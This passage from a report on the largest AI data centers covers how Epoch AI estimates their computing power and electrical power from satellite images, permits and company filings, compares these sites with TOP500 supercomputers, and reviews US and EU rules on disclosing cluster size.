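The largest site's computing performance was close to the trend in mid-2026 and well above it by the end of the year. The largest site's electrical power was above the trend on both dates, even though the study's figures include cooling and the figure for Colossus 2 does not. New Carlisle needs an especially large amount of power for its performance, about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, slightly more than the original Colossus. Epoch AI's $35 billion figure for New Carlisle covers more than hardware. If buildings cost $10 billion per gigawatt, as Pilz and colleagues assume, about $24 billion would be left for hardware, which is still about 50% above the trend.

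The comparison somewhat favors the newer sites, because the study's trend is for connected clusters and Epoch AI's figures are for whole data centers. Even so, the study's extrapolation has, if anything, been too low so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months in the study.

Colossus 2 probably needs between 1.4 and 1.9 gigawatts with cooling, so power no longer has to double every year to reach a 9-gigawatt site by June 2030. Growth of 60 to 70% a year would be enough, which is close to the rate at which the hyperscalers have been increasing their capital spending. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The $200 billion for hardware would be about a fifth of that, though spending may not keep growing this fast.

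Chip supply looks like less of a problem. Pilz and colleagues calculate that 2 million chips would be 1 to 27% of world production in 2030. They expect power to be the main constraint, since 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They think companies may respond by spreading training runs over several sites, as Google and OpenAI reportedly already did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. If this becomes common, a company could have all the computing power in the 2030 extrapolation without building a single cluster of that size.

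## Satellite images and permits: the size and power of individual sites

In January 2026 Elon Musk claimed that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. 3DTested (2026) reported that Epoch AI had found only about 350 megawatts of cooling in satellite images of the site, too little to run the planned 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power even in winter. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center's cooling limits how many chips it can run. Most cooling equipment stands outdoors, so analysts can count it if the images are sharp enough.

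### How Epoch AI estimates a site

Epoch AI's researchers learn of most sites from news reports, company announcements and social media, then look for them in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area, noticed freshly cleared land and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has cooling units around it or on its roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

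Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent but coarse. They show when a company cleared the land and when the roofs went on. Counting the fans on a cooling unit takes commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and it uses the model to estimate a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. Then

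IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for the heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's conversion, every three gallons per minute make one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts:

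144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Epoch AI has obtained a true cooling capacity in only two cases and reports near-perfect estimates in both. Where it had some other reference, such as a known chip count, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. This test slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. According to the product specifications, a unit's real capacity could be twice or half the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it.

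Misidentifying the equipment causes bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

A known chip count gives a more reliable estimate:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. If the chip count is unknown, the researchers work backwards from IT power to estimate it. They guess the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened, then convert the result to H100-equivalents.

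Permits are the other main source of information about a site's power. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Companies often install enough generators to carry the site's full load, so their total capacity can be used to estimate the site's power. The largest AI sites increasingly have less backup capacity than that, so the estimate can be too low.

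Even with this evidence, Epoch AI allows for its IT power estimates being off by a factor of 1.4, and outsiders can check only part of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyze the images.

### Abilene, step by step

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Crusoe, the company that built them, disclosed that each holds about 50,000 Blackwell chips and has 103 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI counts 50,400 chips per building, in the rack version that is worth about 2.53 H100s per chip:

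50,400 × 2.53 = about 127,000 H100-equivalents per building

8 × 127,000 = about 1.02 million H100-equivalents

8 × 103 megawatts = 824 megawatts

The researchers compared Crusoe's figures with other evidence, including the 24-fan chillers around the buildings. Six estimates of a building's total power, including cooling, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147.

Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors on September 10, 2026, that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 megawatts per building. The last two buildings have no such confirmation, so a quarter of the 824 megawatts depends on a comparison of two photographs. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had looked in September 2025. Epoch AI thought at the time that Building 3 had taken seven more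 months to open, so it estimated that the last two buildings would open in early November.

Such analogies can be wrong by months. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating at Abilene, until Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were running, enough for only two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* records that the researchers then halved their estimate and moved the start date for the second pair of buildings to late May.

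Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is harder to estimate than Abilene because it cools its buildings directly with outside air and has no external cooling units to count. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on images of the buildings, regulatory filings and outside reports. It also uses a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which fits the seven buildings then in use. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building opens five months after its roof is finished, but it added four months for the latest two buildings because the equipment around them was incomplete.

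### The largest site since August 2024

Epoch AI published a history of the record in June 2026. The table brings it up to date with later estimates.

| Date | Largest site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 | observed |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 | observed |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 | observed |
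| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 | observed |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 | observed |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 | observed |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 | observed |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 | observed |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 | observed |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | projected for July 1 |
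| By December 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | not in the June history |

The word "observed" applies only loosely to some of these entries, because several of the dates come from rules of thumb like those used at New Carlisle. For record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true computing capacity and within three months of the true date. Prometheus's 4% lead in February 2026 is therefore far too small to establish that Meta had the largest site. Every site in the table was still well ahead of El Capitan, which has the computing capacity of about 44,000 H100s.

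The June history also showed New Carlisle retaking the record on June 21, 2026, with 820,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now dates that expansion to October, when Colossus 2 was already far ahead.

A trend line through the nine observed records and an earlier step in the same data rises 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. When the researchers varied the data at random within the expected errors, most growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. Extended to early December 2026, the line reaches about 1.47 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the latest estimate for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger before the second half of 2027, so the record will probably fall below the trend for a while.

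Electrical power has grown more slowly than computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is a 2.3-fold increase each year. More efficient chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year.

### Power today and in 2028

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first in IT power, Colossus 2 second and Abilene third. It has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 by 300 megawatts, which puts that site first. The table gives each site's capacity as a multiple of the power that LineShine (42.2 megawatts) and El Capitan (about 30) each use while running the HPL benchmark.

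| Site | IT power, megawatts | Relative to LineShine | Relative to El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, latest estimate | 1,246 | 30 | 42 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 25 | 35 |
| Colossus 2, November 6 | 946 | 22 | 32 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 20 | 27 |
| Prometheus | 676 | 16 | 23 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 15 | 21 |

These ratios are somewhat too high because they divide a site's capacity by a supercomputer's measured consumption. At the usual 60 to 80% of capacity, Colossus 2 would use 750 to 1,000 megawatts, or 18 to 24 times as much as LineShine. If Colossus 2's capacity were also overestimated by a factor of 1.4, the low end would be about 530 megawatts, more than twelve times LineShine's consumption.

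A site's capacity can also change when no chips are added or removed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that the site's capacity fell from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 in September 2025, when SpaceXAI had removed some of the chillers and a third substation did not yet appear to be connected. The estimate returned to its earlier level in November, when the substation was due to start supplying power.

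The largest planned sites would roughly double the present record:

| Planned site | Owner or user | IT power, megawatts | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | 1,750 | 2028 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,531 | 2027 |

Fairwater Wisconsin alone would have 54 times LineShine's power. But companies change such plans even after construction begins. OpenAI gave up an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded a cut in the projected capacity of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents.

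Epoch AI's early forecasts were too optimistic. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that five sites would each pass one gigawatt, including cooling, between January and July 2026. With its usual allowances for cooling, Epoch AI's later estimates imply that New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in March instead of January, Colossus 2 by June instead of February, and Abilene around November instead of July. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta would still be slightly short of a gigawatt even if cooling and other overheads added 40% to their IT power. Projections for 2028 could easily be off by more than these few months.

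### The gas turbines at Colossus

The original Colossus had only 8 megawatts of power in July 2024. Epoch AI estimates that two months later, its first 100,000 H100s needed 139 megawatts, not counting cooling. SpaceXAI supplied much of the difference with on-site gas turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put the turbines' capacity in 2025 at about 240 megawatts. SpaceXAI's orders from Solaris exceeded that by most of a gigawatt.

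Gas turbines need air permits, and they are too large and hot to hide. SpaceXAI received a permit in July 2025, and the Southern Environmental Law Center appealed it, using its own satellite images. The file showed that the site was far larger than a supercomputer center, since 240 megawatts would run eight machines like El Capitan.

For Colossus 2, the company put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, at a disused power plant. Epoch AI suggests the company may have hoped for faster approval there. SemiAnalysis counted seven 35-megawatt turbines in operation, or 245 megawatts, and a total of about 460 megawatts including turbines under construction. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 239 megawatts.

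By June 2026 the researchers had three independent routes to the site's size. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. SpaceXAI's own figures in a securities filing, for 440,000 chips in all, came to about 830 megawatts for the servers, or

830 × 1.14 = 946 megawatts of IT power

The lowest of the three results is 10% below the highest, a much smaller gap than Epoch AI's general error of a factor of 1.4 would suggest. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses the figure from the filing.

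In February 2026, Evan Simon published drone footage and thermal images from Southaven in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*. Thermal images help show which installed turbines are running, because a turbine in use is much hotter than an idle one.

The NAACP has sued the company under the Clean Air Act, alleging that it unlawfully installed and operated dozens of turbines to power Colossus 2 (Law360, *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*). The alleged emissions exceed 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra M. Brown refused to dismiss the suit. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, but she has not ruled on whether the company broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss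 NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

The dispute has made Colossus 2 one of the best-documented AI sites, more because of its power supply than its size. There are fewer such records for a site that buys all its electricity from the grid.

### How much of a site works as one machine

A satellite image can't show how a company has connected its chips, so a site's total may overstate the size of its largest machine.

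This matters less if even a small part of a site is larger than the leading supercomputers. New Carlisle's first seven buildings had 300,000 H100-equivalents and 398 megawatts of power, or about 43,000 H100-equivalents and 57 megawatts per building. For Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Blackwell chips, later joined by other clusters. The table compares the computing capacity of these parts with El Capitan's and their power with LineShine's.

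| Part of a site | H100-equivalents | IT power, megawatts | Capacity relative to El Capitan | Power relative to LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One building at New Carlisle | 43,000 | 57 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| One building at Abilene | 127,000 | 103 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| First cluster at Colossus 2 | 278,000 | 239 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| All of Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 34 | 30 |

If each building or cluster counts as a separate machine, Colossus 2's lead over El Capitan shrinks from more than thirtyfold to about sixfold. Abilene's lead falls to about threefold, and New Carlisle's disappears. SpaceXAI would have to divide Colossus 2 into more than thirty parts for the average part to be smaller than El Capitan. That is unlikely, because the company's filing describes clusters several times El Capitan's size.

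The first cluster at Colossus 2 has 110,000 B200s. SoftBank's CHIE-4 reached a 64-bit speed of 33 teraflop/s per B200 on HPL. At that rate, the cluster would score about 3.6 exaflop/s, well above LineShine's 2.2. The next 330,000 chips are B300s, whose combined 64-bit peak is less than 0.5 exaflop/s. So Colossus 2 could probably take first place on the TOP500, but only because of its older B200s, and only if their network is good enough for HPL.

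Several customers may share a site. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool maker Cursor all use Colossus 2, but their shares are not public. An equal split would give each company about 490,000 H100-equivalents, eleven times El Capitan's capacity. Use of an entire site can also pass from one company to another, as when Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips.

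Many of the chips run finished models for users instead of training new ones. A company can split this work among thousands of separate groups of servers without a fast network across the whole site. A site built only for this work would be a very large data center but would not closely resemble a supercomputer, even though its power and peak speed figures would be the same as those of a site built for training.

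Site totals can also understate a company's largest machine if a fast network joins several campuses. SemiAnalysis ranks such groups as single systems. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), the top two in that ranking at the start of the year were Google's sites around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, and New Carlisle was fourth. The Columbus group had an estimated computing capacity of more than a gigawatt, with only about 500 megawatts of it for AI. The rest served Google's other cloud business.

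The Omaha group looks smaller when counted by AI chips alone. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the main site at 199,000 H100-equivalents. Adding its estimates for nearby Papillion and Council Bluffs brings the total to about 440,000, which is ten times El Capitan's but less than a third of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI considers clusters that span several campuses uncommon today, although companies have demonstrated them at smaller scales.

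Prometheus is somewhere between a single site and a group of sites. Epoch AI, quoted in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, describes it as a combination of weatherproof tents, rented space in other companies' facilities and Meta's own traditional buildings. Its total is therefore weaker evidence of a single machine than the total for a uniform campus like Abilene.

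### The Chinese sites and the missing half

Some AI data centers in LineShine's home country also draw far more power than LineShine. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for three of them, with Colossus 2 for comparison.

| Site | Likely chips | H100-equivalents | IT power, megawatts | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | Huawei Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 221 | 1.8 |
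| Huawei Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 81,000 | 170 | 2.1 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 169 | 5.3 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 0.8 |

Each of the three Chinese sites has four to five times LineShine's power. Their computing capacity is about three to eleven times LineShine's, which is equivalent to 11,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The gap between company AI sites and the leading supercomputer therefore also exists within China, though it is much smaller than in the United States. Even the Ulanqab site, which Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* tentatively attributes to ByteDance, has only 8% of Colossus 2's capacity.

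Power is a poor measure of how Chinese and US sites compare in computing capacity, because the Chinese sites use less efficient chips. The Chinese site at Horinger has 14% of Colossus 2's IT power but less than 6% of its computing capacity.

Satellite images can show whether these buildings are running. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these smears, along with condensed vapor above the cooling towers, as evidence that a building is in use. At Zhangbei, in December 2025, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* concludes that those chillers were off, because warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow.

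The computing capacity figures for Chinese sites are much less certain than the power figures, because it is harder to work out what is inside the buildings. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about the chips at another Huawei site, in Wuhu. The site's estimated capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while its estimated power fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Zhangbei's estimated capacity had fallen even further, from 130,000 in the June history to 32,000 in July.

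Zhangbei may not be Alibaba's most important AI site either. Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* describes Zhangjiakou, the area that includes Zhangbei, as Alibaba's largest base in "the cloud computing era." It describes Ulanqab as a newer AI center whose cheap electricity and cool climate attract companies.

In March 2026, Epoch AI's dataset covered about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity. It included 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation, compared with the 20.2 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. By December 3, coverage had risen to an estimated 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The dataset now has 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, and the average site's IT power is nearly four times LineShine's consumption.

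Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and thinks it has found most of the record holders, but it concentrates on the United States and may have missed a large site elsewhere. Much of the capacity missing from its dataset is probably in sites below 100 megawatts, which are harder to find and usually too small to include. Even a 90-megawatt site would have twice LineShine's power.

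## Disclosures required by law

No US or EU law is known to have required owners to publish the size of their clusters, so outsiders have needed satellite images to estimate it. A 2023 US executive order did, however, require companies to report their largest clusters to the government.

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register, on October 30, 2023. Companies had to report where each large cluster was and, in the wording that DatacenterDynamics quotes, "the amount of total computing power available in each cluster." The order set three conditions for a cluster to count:

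- Its machines were in a single data center.
- A network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, either directly or through other machines.
- It had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

Developers also had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would do that many in about 12 days at its peak speed, or in about a month at the 40% utilization that Meta reported for Llama 3.

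### How large a cluster had to be

DatacenterDynamics noticed that the order did not specify a number format, and the format makes a large difference for AI chips. The table applies the threshold to Nvidia's H100.

| Arithmetic | Peak of 100,000 H100s, operations per second | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, matrix units | 0.07 × 10^20 | 1,490,000 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 0.99 × 10^20 | 101,000 |
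| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1.98 × 10^20 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^20 | 25,300 |

The first 100,000 chips at Colossus were 1% short of the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and at twice the threshold in 8-bit. The 8-bit figure seems to fit the order better, since the order referred to a theoretical maximum and included integer operations.

Meta's two clusters, the largest that any company had announced before Colossus, had 24,576 H100s each. Even with sparsity, each fell just short of the order's computing threshold, so Colossus was the first announced cluster to meet the conditions, ten months after Biden signed the order. Google's Papillion site may have met them a few weeks earlier, but only if one fast network connected all its chips. Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at 80,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second.

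No leader of the TOP500 has come near 10^20 operations per second on HPL. El Capitan's first score was less than a fiftieth of that, and LineShine's is about a forty-fifth. The combined score of all 500 machines on the November 2026 list is only a fifth. El Capitan, the American government's fastest machine, comes much closer by the order's measure, because its chips are twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Its 8-bit peak is about 0.87 × 10^20, just below the order's threshold.

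AI sites have since far exceeded the threshold. One building at Abilene has about two and a half times the threshold capacity in 8-bit arithmetic, and Colossus 2 as a whole has 29 times.

### The end of the American scheme

On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule to turn the order into a regular survey, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The law firm Akin Gump summarizes the terms in *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions. The speed threshold stayed at 10^20, but the network threshold rose to 300 gigabits per second. Colossus, with 400-gigabit Ethernet, would still have qualified.

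Akin Gump's summary omits the condition that all the machines be in one data center. Without that condition, a company that joined several campuses with a fast enough network would have had to report them as one cluster.

Another law firm, Steptoe, says the rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons" and was based partly on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. The bureau expected the rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies", according to Hinckley Allen, also a law firm, and a company that failed to report would have risked civil and criminal penalties.

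Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months. The bureau had not issued one when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than five months after Colossus came online. AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

No cluster size reported under the order is known to have been published, even as part of a total. The reports were never meant for publication. The Defense Production Act allows companies to request confidential treatment, and the government can then release the information only if the president decides that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. Under a final rule, officials would have learned how large the clusters were, but probably no one else would have.

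### The European register

The European Union has a broader reporting scheme, designed to save energy. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, except those that serve only defense or civil protection. At 1 to 1.25 kilowatts per chip, a site with 400 to 500 H100s would have to report. A cluster at the American threshold would need about a hundred times as much power.

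A 2024 European Commission regulation requires data centre operators to report annually to a European database on each site's location, floor area, installed IT power, energy and water use, waste heat, renewable energy and data traffic. They don't report how many AI chips they have or how the chips are connected, so even officials with full access to the database can't work out a cluster's training speed from it.

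The directive calls for operators to publish information about each data center, except where the law protects business secrets. The 2024 regulation makes that exception very wide by treating the figures for individual data centers as confidential commercial information. The public sees only national and EU-wide totals and averages, some of them broken down by data center type and size. The top size category starts at 10 megawatts, so it would group a modest AI site with one as large as Colossus 2.

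Even a fully public register would not identify the world's largest cluster, because every site that has held Epoch AI's record since August 2024 is in the United States.

Two newer sets of rules deal with AI models. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document the computing resources, training time and energy they used, and to give this to the EU's AI Office on request. An official could use it to estimate a cluster's speed. For example, if a run took 10^26 operations and 100 days,

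10^26 ÷ (100 × 86,400 seconds) = 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second

At 40% utilization, that would take about 29,000 H100s. The public cannot see this documentation. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, but not the size of their clusters.

### SpaceX's filings

Investors have learned more about private AI clusters than readers of any government register have. American companies that offer shares to the public must disclose whatever is important to an investor's decision, which for some now includes computing capacity.

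SpaceX filed its *S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, in May, shortly after acquiring xAI. Its AI segment has since come to bring in more than half of the company's revenue, with $7.56 billion of the $14.575 billion total in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026).

Epoch AI's June estimate of 946 megawatts for Colossus 2 relies on a count of 440,000 chips from the company's securities disclosures. A company can face lawsuits and penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, which is a good reason to trust its filings more than Musk's premature claim of one gigawatt.

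SpaceX also reports its total "nameplate compute", which was 1.4 gigawatts on June 30 and 1.7 gigawatts on September 30. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips. If each needs as much power as Epoch AI estimates for the site's first 100,000, Colossus 1 needs about 300 megawatts. Adding the 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 gives a total of about 1.25 gigawatts. SpaceX's June figure is 12% higher, which is close for this kind of evidence. If nameplate compute also covers cooling, this estimate rises to between 1.5 and 1.9 gigawatts, which is above SpaceX's June figure.

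The forecasts agree less well. EconoTimes reports that Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. With Epoch AI's latest estimate for Colossus 2, the two sites total only about 1.55 gigawatts, and with its projection for 2027 they would total 1.8. SpaceX may be counting cooling or capacity that Epoch AI has not found, or Johnsen may have been too optimistic. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter, lists future nameplate compute among the forward-looking statements on which investors should not place "undue reliance".

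A company has some choice about what to include, even in a prospectus. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft said the first two clusters at Colossus 2 cost $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed the figure before filing. Anyone who knew how much the company had spent on the clusters could have used it to calculate their power capacity.

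### Contracts in dollars

The filings give mostly dollar figures for computing power. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from SpaceX's prospectus about its agreements with Anthropic, which will pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The passage also confirms that SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, but the prospectus does not include the number of chips Anthropic rents.

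It is tempting to work out the number from the price. Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, an analysis of the prospectus, describes a second contract, under which Google pays $920 million a month for 110,000 chips. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour. At the same price, Anthropic's payment would cover

$1.25 billion ÷ (730 hours × $11.50) = about 149,000 chips

This can't be right, because Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which alone has more chips than that. Robonomics suggests an average of $5 per hour for Anthropic's contract, which gives about 342,000 chips. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed price, and prices vary with the type of chip, the length of the contract and how urgently the customer needs the chips.

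Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, has the same limitation on a larger scale. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) puts the company's commitments for future computing and infrastructure at $542 to $567 billion. They include up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX through 2029. The industry newsletter Global Data Center Hub (2026) warns in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that the filing's measures overlap and can't simply be added. Anthropic left its own figure for total committed spending blank, to be filled in later.

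These commitments reveal little about any one cluster because they run for up to 20 years, cover many suppliers and include capacity that does not exist yet. Global Data Center Hub reports that $321.4 billion of the leases Anthropic had signed by June 30 had not started. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and commit to the chips later, so some of its future sites may have no chip count to disclose.

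The companies that own the largest clusters have even less reason to describe them individually. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic's two largest supply deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of larger totals. Google's deal reportedly covers up to a million chips and more than a gigawatt, but it is one item in a cloud backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars. SpaceX names its smaller contract with Anthropic because it matters more to SpaceX's results. Disclosure therefore depends on how large a cluster is relative to its owner's business, and Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are big enough to include even a record-breaking site in their totals without naming it.

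A supplier's filing is sometimes more informative than the customer's announcement. Anthropic announced a deal with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of Google's chips, but a Broadcom filing gave the amount as about 3.5 gigawatts, as heise online reported in *Anthropic wants over 3.5 gigawatts of computing capacity with Google's TPUs*. The capacity is due from 2027, and the figure does not show how many sites will share it.

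Voluntary statements can be as specific as legally required ones. In announcing its work with Amazon, Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips and would have nearly a gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1,037 megawatts for New Carlisle, where Amazon runs Trainium chips for Anthropic. The two figures are compatible only if nearly all of the capacity is at that site or if Epoch AI's estimate is somewhat high.

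OpenAI, which was preparing for its own listing, told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity for 2025, and Anthropic reported 1.4, according to Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B*. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Dividing OpenAI's capacity by this estimate gives 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is plausible for a mixture of H100s and newer chips. OpenAI's disclosure therefore supports Epoch AI's estimate of the whole fleet, but it can't be used to determine the size of OpenAI's largest cluster.

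Anthropic's prospectus may lead to better evidence about individual sites through its power contracts. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of the planned facilities will rely on their own gas-fired generators, which normally need air permits, as at Colossus. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to American data centers.

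## Why most company clusters never appear on the list

China's national supercomputing centers stopped submitting machines to the TOP500, but Lockwood observes that the large AI and cloud companies "never started submitting". Few of them have said why. John D. Cook's blog suggests that a ranking may not be a priority for them, or that a cluster's network may be too weak, or the cluster too unstable, for a respectable score. Other observers point to secrecy or the cost of the run. Any explanation for the absence of Colossus also has to account for why Microsoft entered Eagle and SoftBank entered CHIE-4.

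### The cost of a run

ServeTheHome, a hardware review site that toured Colossus in 2024, says companies stay off the list because running HPL takes up computing time. Its *US HPC and the DOGE Impact on Next-Gen Supercomputers* argues that an AI chip loses value from the day it goes into service. An owner who runs HPL on a new cluster therefore gives up the cluster's most valuable hours.

Those hours are easy to price roughly. JUPITER's full-system run took two hours and seven minutes, and Robonomics suggested an average of $5 per chip-hour for the computing power that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. At that rate, a run of the same length on 100,000 chips would cost

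100,000 chips × 2.12 hours × $5 = $1.06 million

Pilz and colleagues estimate a cost of $7.1 billion for Colossus's 200,000 chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips would cost about $3.55 billion, and the run would cost 0.03% as much as the hardware. Even at the $11.50 per chip-hour that Google pays SpaceX, the run would cost only $2.4 million. A rate of $5 per chip-hour is probably too high for an H100, since an owner charging that much would recover the price of the hardware in less than ten months.

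Preparing for a benchmark run can take much longer than the run itself. In ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?*, Scott Atchley, Oak Ridge's chief technology officer, recalls that Frontier was stuck at about half its expected speed as the deadline for the June 2022 list approached. The laboratory was "in a full panic" and held daily calls with HPE and AMD until a one-line software change fixed the problem. The staff then rebuilt the machine by day and ran the benchmark by night, finishing at about six in the morning. Atchley says those were the only two weeks he regretted taking the job.

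Two weeks of downtime for a whole cluster would be expensive:

| Time on 100,000 chips | Cost at $5 per chip-hour | Relative to hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| One run as long as JUPITER's | $1.1 million | 0.03% |
| One day | $12 million | 0.3% |
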